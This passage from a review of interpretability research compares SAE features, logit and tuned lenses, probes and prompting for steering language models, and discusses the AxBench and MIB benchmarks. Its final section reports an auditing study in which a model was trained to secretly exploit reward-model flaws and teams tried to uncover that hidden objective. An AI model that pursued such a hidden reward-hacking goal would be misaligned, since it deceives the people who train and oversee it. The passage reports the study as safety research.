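Consistent effects in a single direction were rare in both groups. Features for facts more often had organised effects, but these usually covered several directions. The effects of features for patterns were mostly scattered. The two groups came from different selection procedures, and the pattern tasks have more varied answers, so the features may not account for the whole difference. The rarity of consistent effects is a more robust finding, because it held for all three types of SAE.

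Removing the features for patterns nevertheless sharply reduced accuracy on a task in which the prompt assigns labels to groups of random words and the model has to label a new list. Without nine of these features from one SAE, accuracy fell from 100 to 18.4 per cent. Removing nine others that were active about as often and as strongly left it at 93.6 per cent on average. Across four tasks and three SAEs, removing the selected features always reduced accuracy more than removing matched ones, although the difference was sometimes small (95.7 against 98.3 per cent in one case).

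This is good evidence that the selected sets mediate the model's success on these tasks, and it also explains why steering with them could fail. A feature that helps to copy a word has to promote "enlarged" in one prompt and "georgia" in another, so its effects should be scattered. A researcher who judged the feature only by whether it steers the model towards one topic would wrongly conclude that it was useless.

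Combining features makes prediction even harder. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) proposes a way to measure whether the effects of single features add up to their joint effect. They may not, as in the earlier example of deleting inputs to an OR function.

### Editing activations against simply asking

Many researchers hope to use interpretability to control models, but the obvious alternative is a written instruction in the prompt. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) compared several kinds of edit with prompting on four models (GPT-2 small, Gemma-2 2B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B). They tried to bring one of ten simple topics, such as yoga, coffee or San Francisco, into the model's answers to 210 open-ended prompts.

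One of the methods, the logit lens, treats an internal activation x as if it were the model's final one. It multiplies x by the output matrix D, which gives a score for every word in the vocabulary:

z = x·D

To promote "yoga", the researchers set that word's score to a multiple of the highest score in z. They then used an approximate inverse of D to turn the altered scores back into an activation. The tuned lens uses the same method, but only after applying a correction learned for the layer. The researchers also tested SAE features, probes, and steering vectors made from pairs of sentences.

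An edit succeeded if the topic appeared in the next 30 tokens. A language model rated the text for coherence, and its ratings correlated with human ratings (0.71 to 0.94, depending on the model). The researchers reported the two measures together because a strong enough edit can always force a word into the text, but doing so can turn the text into nonsense.

The two lenses generally worked best among the edits. They succeeded about 50 and 60 per cent of the time while staying within one point of the model's usual coherence. SAE features, probes and steering vectors needed much larger changes to the activations. Prompting gave a better combination of success and coherence than any edit, but it could not be tested on GPT-2 small, which was not trained to follow instructions.

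The test suits the lenses, because each topic is a word or short phrase and the lens directly raises the score of that word. Bhalla and colleagues deliberately chose easy topics to see how well the methods work in favourable conditions. On three harder ones (religion, gendered language and French), no edit worked consistently across models. One edit for religion made a model claim that the piano is "actually a Christian Muslim", and the lenses offered no way to make the model write in French. Prompting was still generally best on these topics.

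The probe results also show that information which can be read from activations isn't necessarily useful for controlling the model. Every probe classified its test sentences perfectly, but pushing activations along its direction was a poor way to make the model write about the topic. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to accidental correlations in the training sentences.

### AxBench and the replies to it

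A larger benchmark followed in January 2025. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, took 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2 2B and 9B and tested both detection and steering. In the detection test, methods had to recognise whether a concept was present in a text. Some of the texts were deliberately misleading, with a related word used in another sense. For steering, the model answered ordinary instructions while the method tried to bring in the concept. A language model then gave the answer 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and being fluent (f):

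score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer scores 0 if any of its three ratings is 0, even if it mentions the concept perfectly but ignores the instruction. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. The researchers used half the instructions to choose the strength of each edit and the other half to score the edit.

The first six rows of the table give the benchmark's steering scores for Gemma-2 9B. The last two are from a later study by Arad and colleagues.

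| Method | How it works | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | An instruction to include the concept | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | Trained edit of the activations | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | Trained low-rank change to the weights | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | One direction, trained for both detection and steering | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of means | Average activation with the concept minus average without | 0.322 | 0.158 |
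| SAE feature | The feature whose label names the concept | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE feature, repeated | The same, in the later study | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE feature, selected | Only features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

SAEs were not competitive at detection either. The difference of means was among the best methods for detecting a concept but one of the weakest for producing it.

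The original comparison put SAEs at a disadvantage because it took its concepts from automatically written labels for SAE features. If a label was wrong, the benchmark tested the SAE feature on a concept it had never represented, while the trained methods learned that concept from up to 144 examples. The low score therefore measures SAEs together with their labels. This is relevant to someone who wants to use published features today, but it is weaker evidence about what the feature directions themselves can do.

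Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, which is correct against the benchmark's published scores. Against their own run without selection, the gain was smaller, from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge caused the gap between their unselected run and the published one. Their average with selection also leaves out every concept whose feature failed the threshold, whereas the other methods were scored on all of them.

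Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried to correct the labels instead. They matched SAE features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and kept the 50 best matches that passed a threshold for the output score. They chose a separate strength for each feature. With these changes, SAE steering came close to LoRA's score on the benchmark. However, they used different concepts and layers, and kept only concepts for which the SAE had a suitable feature, so the scores are not directly comparable.

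The two replies change the middle of the ranking. SAE features can be useful for steering if the researcher tests their effects first, and many of the early failures came from bad labels or bad choices of feature. But prompting stayed ahead in both. Jørgensen and Hansen note that the comparison can seem unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions. It is fair when the user only wants a certain output, such as an answer about baseball. Activation edits are more valuable where instructions fail, for instance when a model doesn't follow them or when the aim is to change its behaviour without an instruction in the prompt. These benchmarks don't test such cases.

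### Why the best control method may explain nothing

Prompting is the clearest example of controlling a model without explaining its mechanism. Telling a model to mention baseball is the most reliable way tested to make it do so, but this does not show how the model turns the instruction into an answer. Activation edits act inside the network, but the comparisons give several reasons to doubt that a successful edit has found the relevant part, in addition to the dormant pathways and fragile steering described earlier.

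Bhalla and colleagues compared the directions in which the different methods moved the activations. The edits made with SAE features were almost at right angles to those made with the lenses, even when both produced the topic. The three-unit network of Makelov and colleagues shows how this can happen. Changing its dormant unit h2 controls the output just as effectively as changing h3, but only h3 carries the input to the output. An experimenter who tried only h2 would have a perfect success rate but identify the wrong mechanism. In a language model, both directions may play some part in ordinary text, or neither may, and we can't tell which from the success rate alone.

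Training an SAE well also seems to matter less for editing than it should if edits worked by finding the model's own variables. Hoang and colleagues cite Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who froze parts of SAEs at random values and found that these SAEs performed about as well as fully trained ones at causal editing. If partly random features do as well as learned ones, good performance on that test is poor evidence that the learned features are real parts of the model.

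*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a milder version of the same problem. SAEs trained on 5 million tokens recovered much of the behaviour of an SAE trained on 500 million, in reconstructing activations and in several other functional tests. But individual features became more reproducible as the amount of training data grew. Two researchers could therefore have SAEs that perform equally well but contain different features, and so explain the same model differently.

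### Searching for mechanisms and planted behaviours

Some tests measure directly whether a method finds the right place in a network. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for this, *MIB*, with four tasks and five language models. One part compares methods for finding circuits, the components and connections that a model needs for a task. Fast gradient-based estimates of patching effects did best, along with methods that learn which components to leave out. The other part compares ways of finding a single variable, such as the position of the right answer, inside an activation. Distributed alignment search (DAS) did best, and SAE features did no better than untransformed activations.

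These results are better evidence about mechanisms than a steering score is, because the methods have to predict what happens when a particular component or variable changes, but they still mostly support claims about mediation. DAS has an advantage in the benchmark's second part because it is trained to succeed at the kind of swap used in the test, and the planted pathways in Liu and Chen's study showed that it can succeed through a shortcut. A circuit that passes an ordinary removal test can also fail an adversarial one, as the six-part explanation of "The princess lost" did.

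Researchers can test methods by planting a behaviour in a model and seeing whether the methods uncover it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and training data all found the hidden objective. Their techniques included examining SAE features, trying to provoke revealing answers, and searching the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not find the objective.

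The study shows that access to a model's weights and training data can lead to a discovery that matters for safety, but it does not show how much each contributed. A team may find the cause of a behaviour by searching the data, without analysing the network. With only four teams, differences in skill or luck could also have affected the result. A more informative comparison would give many teams of similar ability the same model and data, and let only half of them use activations and weights.
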